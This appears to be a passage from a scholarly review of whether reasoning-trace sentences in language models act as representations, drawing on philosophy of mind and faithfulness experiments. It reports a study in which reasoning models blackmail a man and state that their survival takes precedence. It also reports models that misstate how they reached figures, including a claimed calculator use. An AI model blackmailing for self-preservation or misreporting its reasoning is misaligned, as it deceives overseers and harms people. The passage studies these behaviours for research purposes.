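First, the patient and the shoppers explained what they had already done, so their explanations could not have caused it. A model's trace comes before the answer and can affect it. Their explanations are more like the one a model gives when a user asks for it after the answer. For the same reason, experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's cannot show that inner speech before a decision has no effect on it.

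The causes of the error also differ. The patient's left hemisphere lacked the information it needed, whereas a transformer that fails to mention a hint in its prompt can still read the hint at every step. Its omission has to come from what it learned to write, and Šekrst suggests that training rewards models for giving reasons that people find acceptable.

### Narrative theories of consciousness

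Šekrst uses the likeness to argue that two research programmes conflict. Narrative theories hold that conscious experience depends partly on a story the brain tells about itself. The story is selective and partly wrong, because whatever produces it cannot observe the underlying processes. Safety researchers want to make traces accurate so that people can check what models are doing. If they succeed, they will change the property that a consciousness test based on narrative theories would look for.

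The argument is explicitly conditional. Šekrst does not claim that language models are conscious or that such theories are true, and thinks safety should come first. Šekrst asks only that developers record the training that changes traces, so that later researchers can take it into account.

Šekrst considers the objection that a trace might be accurate by coincidence. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". If it also wrote that Dallas is in Texas, the trace would match the processing, even though no part of the model had inspected its activations. Šekrst replies that safety researchers want the computation to cause the trace, because a coincidental match could fail at any time. That causal link would give the model the access to itself that narrative theories rule out.

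The reply leaves out another way a trace could be accurate. Developers could train a model so that it cannot reach the answer without its written steps. The trace would then be accurate about those steps because the model uses them to reach the answer, and the model would not have to observe itself. A narrative theorist could still count such a model as a narrator without access to its own workings, so the conflict would be much smaller than Šekrst supposes.

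Šekrst's description of traces as largely after-the-fact is also too strong for mathematics, where the small models in Kurtulush's experiment lost most of their accuracy when they answered without writing a trace. Anyone who rejects narrative theories can ignore the conflict. For example, if Churchland is right that consciousness comes with recurrent wiring, the accuracy of a trace is irrelevant to consciousness. Accepting Dennett's Joycean machine does not commit anyone to a narrative theory either, because its sentences affect later thinking whether or not they also describe it.

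### Language models as inner speech

Buckner proposes treating a language model as a model of one human faculty, language, and using it as the inner speech of a larger system with separate components for perception, memory and action. He thinks comparing a language model with a whole mind is a mistake. He was writing about GPT-4-generation models, and some of the weaknesses he lists, such as trouble with deduction from unfamiliar material, are much milder in current models. His proposal does not depend on these weaknesses, since a strong reasoner could also serve as one component among several.

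His clearest example is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. In one simulated task, a person told it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component described the scene in words, the language model wrote a goal and a first step ("Pick up the yellow block and place it in the blue bowl"), and another component reported whether the step had worked. Every report went into the same text, which the language model continued. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the lift had failed, the system proposed finding a lighter one.

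This setup is closer to Dennett's virtual wire than an ordinary trace is, because its sentences carry information between components that have no other connection, whereas a trace's sentences go back to the network that wrote them. It also matches Smolensky's loop better at the stage where an ordinary trace matches it least, because the robot acts and then gets a report of what happened.

Tree of Thoughts, another of Buckner's examples, fits Dennett's account less well. It lets a model propose several next steps, rates them, and continues from the best. It was tested on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. For instance, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of problems, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 by itself. But an ordinary search program decides which steps to keep and where to go next, and that program is a simple version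 of the central controller that Dennett wanted to do without.

Buckner's idea succeeds as an engineering proposal if systems built on it work, but as an account of people it depends on the disputed claim that inner speech coordinates other abilities. He cites experiments in which adults who had to repeat sentences became worse at combining the shape of a room with other clues to find their way. As in other suppression experiments, the repetition may simply have distracted them. Buckner accepts that people with little inner speech reason well, and concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several.

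The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan has a more basic doubt. Inner speech seems to consist of imagined sounds, and he does not see how a sound could also carry its own interpretation to the rest of the mind. Buckner suggests that artificial systems could help settle this, because neural networks are good at translating between formats such as text and images. If a robot's other components can use its sentences, inner speech could in principle do the same job in people, but we would need evidence about brains to know whether it does.

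## What would make trace sentences a second level of representation?

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that a thing is a representation because of the job it does, whatever its shape. In Ramsey's example, driftwood on an empty beach happens to spell out "UNINHABITED BEACH" but doesn't represent anything. If a walker then found that the pieces matched the route to a nearby lake and used them as a map, the driftwood would become a representation.

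People use "23 times 4 is 92" as a representation whenever they check a model's work. For trace sentences to be a second level of representation, the model has to use them that way too. Ward (2026) takes two separate questions from Ramsey's book: what makes a state function as a representation, and what it represents if it does. These questions need separate answers for a trace, because a model might use "92" to represent something other than the number 92.

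### Five tests

Philosophical work on representation suggests five tests for whether a trace sentence belongs to a second level of representation. It should affect later processing, and do so through its content. It should combine with other sentences in inference. It should be capable of being false in a way that explains an error. Generalisations about it should hold even when the underlying activations differ.

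Many things affect a process without representing anything. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey replies that how he digests a cold beer depends on what he has already eaten, but the beer doesn't designate that food. In the same way, even a row of dots in a trace could affect the answer by giving the model more positions to process.

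A useful sentence often makes information more explicit. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh measures explicitness by how much computation a reader needs to extract the information. "5" is a more explicit way to write a number than "the fifth root of 3125". When a model is asked "What is 23 times 14?", writing "92" for 23 times 4 adds no fact that the question didn't already determine, but later passes no longer have to compute it. The benefit depends on the reader, and a model that can easily multiply 23 by 4 in one pass gains little. Kirsh (2010) adds in *Thinking with external representations* that written representations persist, so people can refer back to them and restate them in other forms.

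The second test concerns why the sentence has its effect. Ramsey points out that people ordinarily think beliefs cause actions because of what they are about. For example, the belief that the stove is on makes someone reach for the dial because that belief is about the stove. Many philosophers settle for the weaker claim that beliefs affect one another in ways that fit their contents, even if something other than content causes those effects. The weaker claim is easier to test in a trace.

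*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical item that carries it. Some effects depend only on the vehicle. In a reply to critics, Shea gives the example of priming, in which recently seeing a word makes people quicker to recognise it. Similarly, a model might be more likely to write "92" simply because that token is already in the text.

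A sentence with content should also support different conclusions when combined with different sentences. For example, "23 times 4 is 92" leads to 322 when combined with "23 times 10 is 230", and shows that four boxes of 23 pens won't fit when combined with "the shelf holds 90 pens". If the sentence's only effect were to trigger "322", it would be more like a switch than a premise. Ward similarly holds that instructions count as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours.

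The possibility of error is central for both Ramsey and Shea. Correct representations help explain why a system succeeds, and false ones help explain why it fails. If a model writes "23 times 4 is 82" and then answers 312, the false sentence explains why the answer is exactly ten too low. If the model instead answers 322, which is correct, or 517, the false sentence doesn't explain the answer.

Shea uses a rifle to explain why generalisations matter. When a finger pulls the trigger, the firing pin shoots forward and the bullet flies off. Saying that the pin represents "the finger has moved, so fire" only relabels one step in a causal chain that we already understand. By contrast, when experimenters have trained a monkey to choose the larger of two collections, the same signal in its brain can result from many different sights and sounds and lead to many different arm movements. These cases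 have the number of objects in common, which a description of the individual causal chains would miss.

"92", "ninety-two" and "four 23s make 92" produce different activations, and models with different weights process each of them differently. If all these versions lead to 322 when the model also has 230, their shared content explains why, which a list of activations would not. This generalisation could be useful even if it held only approximately, as Smolensky expected of most symbolic descriptions.

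These ideas need some adjustment to apply to traces. Shea's theory is about representations simpler than beliefs or sentences, and it ties content to functions that come from processes such as natural selection or learning with feedback. Reinforcement learning on traces seems close enough to learning with feedback. Ramsey's view is harder to apply. He thinks maps and other representations that resemble their objects can function as representations inside a mechanism, but that conventional symbols such as words cannot do so without a mind to interpret them. A network that has learned the conventions of English may be an adequate interpreter, but anyone who claims this has to describe what the network does with a word without assuming that it understands the word.

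### The case for redescription

A transformer converts each token it has written back into numbers before using it. Someone who knew the weights, the tokens' ID numbers and the result of each random draw used to pick a token could calculate the whole trace without knowing any English. The numerical process alone therefore seems to cause the trace.

Philosophers call the general form of this reasoning the exclusion argument. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it, except in unusual cases such as two bullets hitting a target together. The text, the weights and the draw are sufficient for each new token. The meaning of "23 times 4 is 92" is neither another number in the calculation nor an independent cause like the second bullet, so it causes nothing.

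Even if this argument succeeds, it applies only to a sentence's meaning. The tokens are among the inputs to the next pass, so they are an earlier step in the same causal chain. Showing that a written sentence has no effect at all would require experiments showing that the model would have carried on in the same way without it.

Others doubt that content explains much, whether or not it causes anything. Egan argues that content is not strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science, and that even in Shea's theory it serves only as a heuristic. Shea describes this as the charge that his account would make contents "explanatorily otiose". Ramsey makes a related claim about most of the supposed representations in newer theories of the mind. According to Sprevak's review of his book, Ramsey thinks scientists could call them causal relays or dispositions and continue much as before. On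 this view, "92" would be a relay between two stretches of arithmetic.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) shares with Churchland a further reason to distrust sentences. Words are discrete, so they make the state behind them look more definite than it is. Churchland compares a spoken sentence to the one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, but the trace will contain only "yes". The comparison fits what a reader sees, but a projection normally has no effect on the solid, whereas the model's next pass starts from "yes", along with whatever the cache preserves of the earlier uncertainty.

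The blogger William Benzon accused Dennett himself of mere redescription. New Savanna's *Dennet's WRONG* (2015) discusses Dennett's claim that learning installs virtual machines for long division, speaking French, flying a plane and sight-reading Mozart. Benzon objects that a programmer would call long division a routine in an arithmetic machine. He also argues that brains differ from computers in important ways, since nobody can remove a person's Basque and leave everything else intact, as one can when wiping a program from a disk. In New Savanna's *Follow-up on Dennett and Mental Software* (2015), he concludes that "virtual machine" is "a technical label without technical content" that only gives Dennett another way to describe the same neural processes.

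Benzon quotes Dennett's earlier defence that these skills, once learned, shape the whole brain's dispositions so strongly that they create higher levels of explanation, which can predict what people do. Benzon is right that the term "virtual machine" adds little, since nothing Dennett says about speaking French depends on how programmers build virtual machines. But he objects more to the software vocabulary than to the idea of levels, and he agrees with Dennett that nobody can understand the brain by staying at the level of neurons.

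It is also harder to argue that trace sentences are only a redescription of the processing, because they are fed back into the network, whereas a theorist's description of a virtual machine in the brain is not fed back into the brain. A critic could at most say that a trace sentence's English meaning is a redescription of what its tokens do.

### Can meaning make a difference?

The exclusion argument would rule out much more than meaning as a cause. Shea points out that if causes at a deeper level always excluded those at a higher one, molecules would exclude neurons, and fundamental physics would exclude molecules, though it is debatable whether there are causes in fundamental physics at all. The same applies to a transformer, whose activations are themselves a higher-level description of voltages in a chip. Anyone who treats the activations as causes has already accepted that there can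 be causes at a higher level.

One response is that levels don't compete when one makes up the other. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give another, distinguishing being a cause from being relevant to an explanation. For example, a square peg won't go into a round hole of the same area. Forces between particular bits of wood stop it, but the peg's squareness explains why some such forces were bound to stop it. Shea thinks content is at least relevant in this way, and stays neutral on whether it is also a cause.

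Interventionist accounts of causation, the best known of which is James Woodward's, go further. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, while leaving other influences on Y alone, would change Y. Dennett makes a similar point in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York can read it. Changing the sign's colour or typeface would affect the crowd much less than changing what people take it to mean. Dennett holds that finding a pattern that predicts the effects of such changes is finding a causal power.

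An experimenter could do the same with a trace. Changing "92" to "82" changes the meaning, so the answer should become 312. Changing "92" to "ninety-two" changes the tokens but not the meaning, so the answer should stay at 322. To imitate the move to Tokyo, the experimenter could leave the sentence unchanged and insert a note before it that its product is ten too high. The same sentence should then lead to 312.

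A defender of exclusion will reply that each of these experiments, including the one with the note, also changes some tokens, and that the tokens caused the results. Nobody can change what a text means while keeping every token and everything about the reader the same. The interventionist can accept this and point out that we can predict from the meaning which token changes will affect the answer, and how. That is a good reason to explain the answer by the meaning. Whether the meaning is also a cause in its own right depends on which theory of causation is correct, and experiments on language models can't settle that.

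### Real patterns

Dennett's paper also responds to the worry that a complete low-level account makes a higher level redundant. He starts with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except that some dots are the wrong colour. A full list needs 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" can be much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

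His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on becomes or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell becomes or stays off. These rules alone determine how the grid changes.

No cell in the grid moves, but a group of five cells called a glider seems to travel diagonally across it. A person who thinks in terms of gliders can predict a great deal with little effort. Mathematicians have proved that such parts could form a universal computer, which could play chess. An observer who knew that the cells formed a chess-playing computer could guess its next move from the chess position, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The guess would carry a small risk of error, because stray cells might break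 the machine.

Fixed rules determine the whole output of a transformer that always picks the likeliest token. In a large model, describing the activations takes more than a million numbers per token for the cache alone. Yet the single sentence "It has 230 and 92 and is about to add them" is enough to predict what comes next. So the higher-level description can still be useful even though the numbers determine the output.

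Dennett's criterion allows rival patterns in the same data, however. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella but agree about most of what she will do. When they disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. In Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact about whose account of her beliefs is correct. Similarly, a reader who takes a trace at face value and another who takes it as a code might both predict the model's behavior well.

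A real pattern also doesn't need a vehicle. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. By Dennett's criterion, a model could count as believing that 23 times 4 is 92 even if it had written nothing. *Real Patterns* therefore supports the use of higher-level descriptions, but it can't show that the written sentence carries the content.

Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of such patterns, and proposes a stricter criterion, that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could faithfully translate its physical states into that pattern. This would rule out a reading of a trace that needed a separate dictionary entry for every sentence, but would still allow a reading that decodes a simple code, because "subtract ten from every number" is a very short program.

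### The argument from sampling

The random draw seems to offer a quicker refutation of the redescription view. Suppose a model could start with either multiplication, and gives "23 times 10" a probability of 0.6 and "23 times 4" a probability of 0.4. The activations before the draw are the same whichever the software draws. They do not fix the sentence, so the sentence can't merely restate them. If the software draws the less likely step, the text gains

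$$-\log_2 0.4 \approx 1.32 \text{ bits}$$

that the earlier activations had left open. The likelier step would add 0.74 bits. Every later pass then starts from a text that includes the choice.

This is correct when the model samples, but many systems always take the most likely token. In that case the model always starts with "23 times 10", the activations determine the sentence, and the text gains no bits. The resulting trace could match a sampled one word for word, and the network would process both in the same way. If sampling made sentences a second level, turning it off would remove that level even when the network and the text stayed the same.

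Even when the software samples tokens, the extra bits come from its random number generator. Levy and colleagues treat the generator's starting number, or seed, as part of the call to the model, so each new token is a function of the text and the seed. Dennett notes that most computers generate random numbers with a short program, so anyone with the program and the seed could predict them.

The larger problem is that the number of bits a token adds doesn't measure how much it contributes to the argument. A model might give "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4. Drawing "thus" adds 1.32 bits but makes no difference to the argument. Once the model has written "23 times 4 is", the token "92" might have a probability of 0.97. It then adds only 0.04 bits, even though the next step depends on it. Kirsh's notion of explicitness fits this case better, since "92" is valuable because it puts what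 the question had already settled into a usable form.

Sampling shows that writing a sentence can commit a model to one of several routes. An arbitrary mark could do the same if the model had learned to follow different routes after different marks.

### State over Tokens

In *State over Tokens* (December 2025), Levy and colleagues describe the trace without relying on its English meaning. They call the sequence "reasoning tokens" when they mean what the model uses, and "reasoning text" when they mean what a reader understands. They want to explain how the tokens can help produce the answer, and sometimes read like a logical argument, without being a faithful explanation of the computation.

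They answer that the tokens are the stored state of a process that continues over many cycles. Unlike a log, this state only has to contain what the process needs to continue, so it can leave out most of the work done in each cycle. Different computations can also lead to the same state. A reader follows the trace as a story, but each cycle takes in all the text so far at once.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in many counting problems. It begins with $C_0 = 1$, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

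$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}$$

Imagine a simple function that reads the numbers so far, works out the next one and adds it to the list. From 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 it gets

$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

The function needs all five numbers to produce 42, but the list doesn't show how. Someone who saw only the list could guess the formula but couldn't be sure. Another function might compute two numbers in each cycle and write down only the second, leaving only 1, 5, 42. A third might use their add-ten code and produce 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

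Levy and colleagues conclude from these variations that a trace may leave out much of the computation, and that its symbols may not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Even "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something unrelated to reconsidering. They also conclude that the text and the state are completely different kinds of entity that happen to share the same tokens, and that humans have never experienced anything like this before.

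The warnings are sound, but the conclusion is too strong. When a child doing column addition writes a small 1 above the next column, the 1 is a stored state that anyone who knows the method can also read. The Catalan numbers themselves pass most of the tests for representation. If somebody changes 14 to 15, the function gives 44, which is what the formula gives if that number is 15. The false entry explains the error by combining with the other entries.

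So the list is a poor explanation of how the function works, but its entries still represent numbers, even in the coded version, where "24" represents 14. A premise doesn't have to explain how the reasoner arrived at it. Tokens that are stored state may also have content, but *State over Tokens* casts doubt on whether readers can assume they know what that content is.

In reply to this doubt, Levy and colleagues themselves hypothesize that training on vast amounts of human text may lead models to use words with their ordinary meanings, because a private code would go against what they had learned or require extra computation. This seems most plausible for traces that closely resemble ordinary writing, and less so after long reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

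They also see a tension in asking a trace to be a faithful explanation. The same tokens would have to carry the computation forward and describe it, and tokens that work best for one purpose may work badly for the other. This is a problem for anyone who wants the trace to give a complete account of the computation. It matters much less for a sentence like "23 times 4 is 92", which can state an intermediate result correctly without describing how the network found it.

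### What each position predicts

The positions differ on what would happen if somebody altered a trace. Suppose a model has written the products 230 and 92, which it needs to reach the answer 322, and somebody changes 92 to 82. The example assumes that the model can't easily recalculate the products. Otherwise it might detect the error and ignore it, as a careful person would, and the sentence would seem to play no part in the reasoning even though the model had read and rejected it.

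The experimenter also has to check for simple codes, such as adding ten to the product. Changing "102" to "92" in that code would lower the model's answer by ten, just as changing "92" to "82" would in a model that used ordinary numbers. The experimenter could tell the two apart by writing the correct product, "92", into the trace in ordinary notation. The model with the code would treat it as 82 and get the sum wrong.

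The view that tokens are stored state is hard to refute because it makes the fewest definite predictions: it allows for any code, including plain English. The results may also differ between sentences, since a trace can mix premises the model relies on with remarks it never uses.

| Change to the trace | Redescription | Stored state in an unknown code | Second level with ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
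| Replace "23 times 4 is 92" with filler of the same length | Still 322 | The answer gets worse | The answer gets worse |
| Change "92" to "82" | Still 322 | The answer may change, but not necessarily to 312 | 312 |
| Change "92" to "ninety-two" | Still 322 | The answer may change | Still 322 |
| Add a note that the product is ten too high | Still 322 | No definite prediction | 312 |
| Ask whether four boxes of 23 pens fit on a shelf for 90 | The sentence makes no difference | No definite prediction | The model uses 92 to answer no |
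| Give the trace to a different model that needs the steps | No help | Helps if the other model uses the same code | Helps if the other model can read English |

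## What do experiments show about the work trace sentences do?

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 times 14 and mentions that a colleague got 92 for 23 times 4. The model writes "I worked out that 23 times 4 is 92", adds 230 and answers 322. An experimenter changes the colleague's figure to 94 and runs the model again, and it writes "I worked out that 23 times 4 is 94". The model was copying the figure, so its claim to have worked it out is false. The experimenter then returns to the first trace, deletes the colleague's remark from the prompt and changes 92 to 82 in the model's sentence. When the model continues from there, it answers 312. So the model used the sentence as a premise, even though the sentence misreports where the number came from.

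The reverse could also happen. A model might truthfully write that it is copying a colleague's figure and then answer without using it.

Some experiments test whether a sentence in the trace affects what follows, and a few of those also test whether it does so through its ordinary meaning. Others test whether the trace accurately describes what produced the answer. Researchers use "faithful" for both properties, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Most of the experiments use open models, because researchers need to edit the trace or read the activations.

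### Editing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that predates models trained to reason. Its traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

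The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, as the ordinary meaning of the false sentence would predict. Because 6% was not one of the choices, the model picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

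Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. But a code in the numbers or the order of the steps could have survived the rewording.

Removing a trace can have a very different effect from replacing it with a misleading one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Each model changed at most 20% of its answers when an ellipsis replaced the trace, but more than half when a misleading trace replaced it. The models could answer without a trace, but still followed one when they had it.

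### Resampling sentences

Instead of writing the edits themselves, researchers can let the model produce alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten hard mathematics problems and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, with an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started afresh from the same point. They then compared the final answers:

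$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$A$ is the answer when the model keeps sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it instead writes $T_i$, a sentence with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. If a sentence raises the chance of one of two answers from 50% to 90%, its importance is about 0.51.

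Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. In a different test, which stops the model after each sentence and forces an answer, calculations had the most influence. Both results make sense because a model with a plan will usually do the calculation the plan requires. If the model continues without "23 times 4 is 92", it is likely to produce the same product a little later, so the calculation gets a low score in the first test even if the answer depends on it.

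In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first heads towards 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The 13th sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal, and it sharply raises the share of continuations that reach 19. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

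The sample is only 20 traces from one model. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not properly account for sentences whose content would have come up anyway, or for the model correcting its own errors.

Their follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), deals with the first problem by resampling until a sentence's content no longer appears anywhere later in the trace. They tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man over an affair. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were easy to remove, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift from 50% to 53% in a two-way choice would have an importance of about 0.002. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail mattered more. The stated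 motive was therefore probably not the cause, though other sentences in the same trace did affect the outcome.

Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much a trace matters. The larger effects can't come from a hidden doubt that was already there, as they might in a person, because the model starts from the same activations whichever sentence the software draws.

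The study's best evidence about ordinary meaning comes from a different task, in which Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and grouped the sentences by meaning. Sentences in the same group tended to have similar effects in different traces. For example, different ways of writing that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. A second level of representation should support this kind of generalisation, since the wording and activations differ while the effect stays much the same. However, a program judged which sentences were similar, and sentences with similar meanings also tend to share words.

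### Extra tokens without words

A trace gives a model more information and, because it adds tokens, more computation. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the sentences with filler such as dots. Lanham and colleagues gave a model up to as many filler tokens as there were in the longest trace for each question. Accuracy did not improve on any task, so the extra computation alone was not enough for that model.

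Other researchers found more use for filler. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reports that 2024 work by Pfau and colleagues suggested filler could extend what a transformer can compute, and that Goyal and colleagues improved reasoning by adding special pause tokens.

Some newer models benefit from filler without special tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. Compared with an immediate answer, every type of filler helped with counting variables, some types helped with multiplication, and none helped with arithmetic. Filler never did as well as an ordinary trace.

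*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in several other open models, but only when the filler comes between the question and the answer. This is expected, since positions cannot draw on what comes after them. Dots after the question allow more parallel processing, but unlike a written "92", they add no dependent steps.

These experiments show that a model can do useful computation that does not appear in the text. Ordinary traces still work better, so the experiments don't show that the words in those traces are merely filler.

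Filler can also lower accuracy. A sequence of Fibonacci numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication by 1.5%, whereas names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it almost to zero. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* suggests that some filler changes the kind of response the model gives. So if accuracy falls when filler replaces a trace, the cause may be the loss of the original words or the filler itself.

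### Training on the wrong traces

Another way to test how much a trace's content matters is to train a model on traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the shortest path, and the solution.

The search used an algorithm called A*, which gives each cell $n$ a score,

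$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is 3 steps from the start, and 2 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. A program can check every step of such a record, which is rarely possible with a trace in English.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models on the same mazes and solutions but gave each maze the search record of a different one. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved:

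| Traces in training | Same type of maze | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From a different maze | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The models trained on irrelevant records never produced a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct records. Among models trained on more open mazes, those trained on irrelevant records did much better, scoring 89.1% against 56.2%.

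The improvement did not require relevant content. The extra tokens may have let the models do more computation, as filler tokens can, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism.

Models trained on correct traces may still rely on them. Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced varying shares of the correct traces in a smaller training set with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell when they replaced a few traces, then recovered as they replaced most of them. One explanation is that a model trained mostly on correct traces learns to rely on them, so an occasional irrelevant one causes errors, while a model trained only on irrelevant traces has to learn another way to solve the maze.

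Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution after an invalid trace. In the table's second row, 97.7% of correct solutions to the familiar type of maze had valid traces, but the proportion was lower for other models and mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence that the meaning of the trace matters little. But their checker rejects an entire trace for one illegal operation, so an invalid trace may still contain many steps that the model used, just as a person can make a mistake in their working and still get the right answer.

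*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar pattern in school-level mathematics, in models trained only on valid traces. When a problem needed 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid traces, compared with 31.6% when it needed 23. A reader who trusts a trace because the answer is right will therefore be wrong more often on longer problems. Checking whether a trace is valid cannot show whether the model used it, since an answer can depend on an invalid trace or be reached without relying on a valid one.

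### Tracing where a sentence came from

Researchers can also compare the text with the activations that produced it. In the study that found rhyme plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers did this for arithmetic. They mapped how the model's components influenced one another and tested the map by suppressing some components. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its activations showed it computing the square root of 64, much as its trace implied.

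The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for the model to calculate. In one trace, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and thought the model was guessing, though their method could have missed one. In another trace, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, which the model had to reach by multiplying the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace led to the new one.

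The 0.8 is like the number copied from a colleague. Its stated origin is false, but multiplying it by 5 does give 4, so the next step may well depend on it. Knowing where a number came from doesn't show what the model does with it. These were also only a few selected examples from an old model.

### Predicting the answer before the trace

A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations of their five models just before the trace began, on questions with two possible answers. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

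$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then rated each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction $w$. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers, the probe scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where traces generally helped most.

A model may need the trace to reach an answer even if a probe can predict that answer before the trace begins. On the task of spotting anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen-2.5-7B's final answers almost perfectly before the trace began, yet the model's accuracy rose from 75.2% without a trace to 87.0% with one. The prompt and the weights might make it very likely that a model will take certain steps and reach a certain answer, but the model could still need those steps to reach it.

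Cox and colleagues also added a multiple of $w$ to the activations to push the model towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and did so much more reliably than pushing in an unrelated direction. When pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, one model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were still true but the conclusion did not follow from them. A preference for an answer can therefore produce the reasons given for it. However, the researchers kept pushing throughout the trace and the answer, so the experiment cannot show that the answer was fixed beforehand.

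Stronger evidence comes from larger reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial traces. They also stopped the models at various points and forced them to answer, and they asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. They used MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

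On MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before it appeared in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, both the probes and the reader started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the two improved as the trace went on, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate:

| | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
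| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

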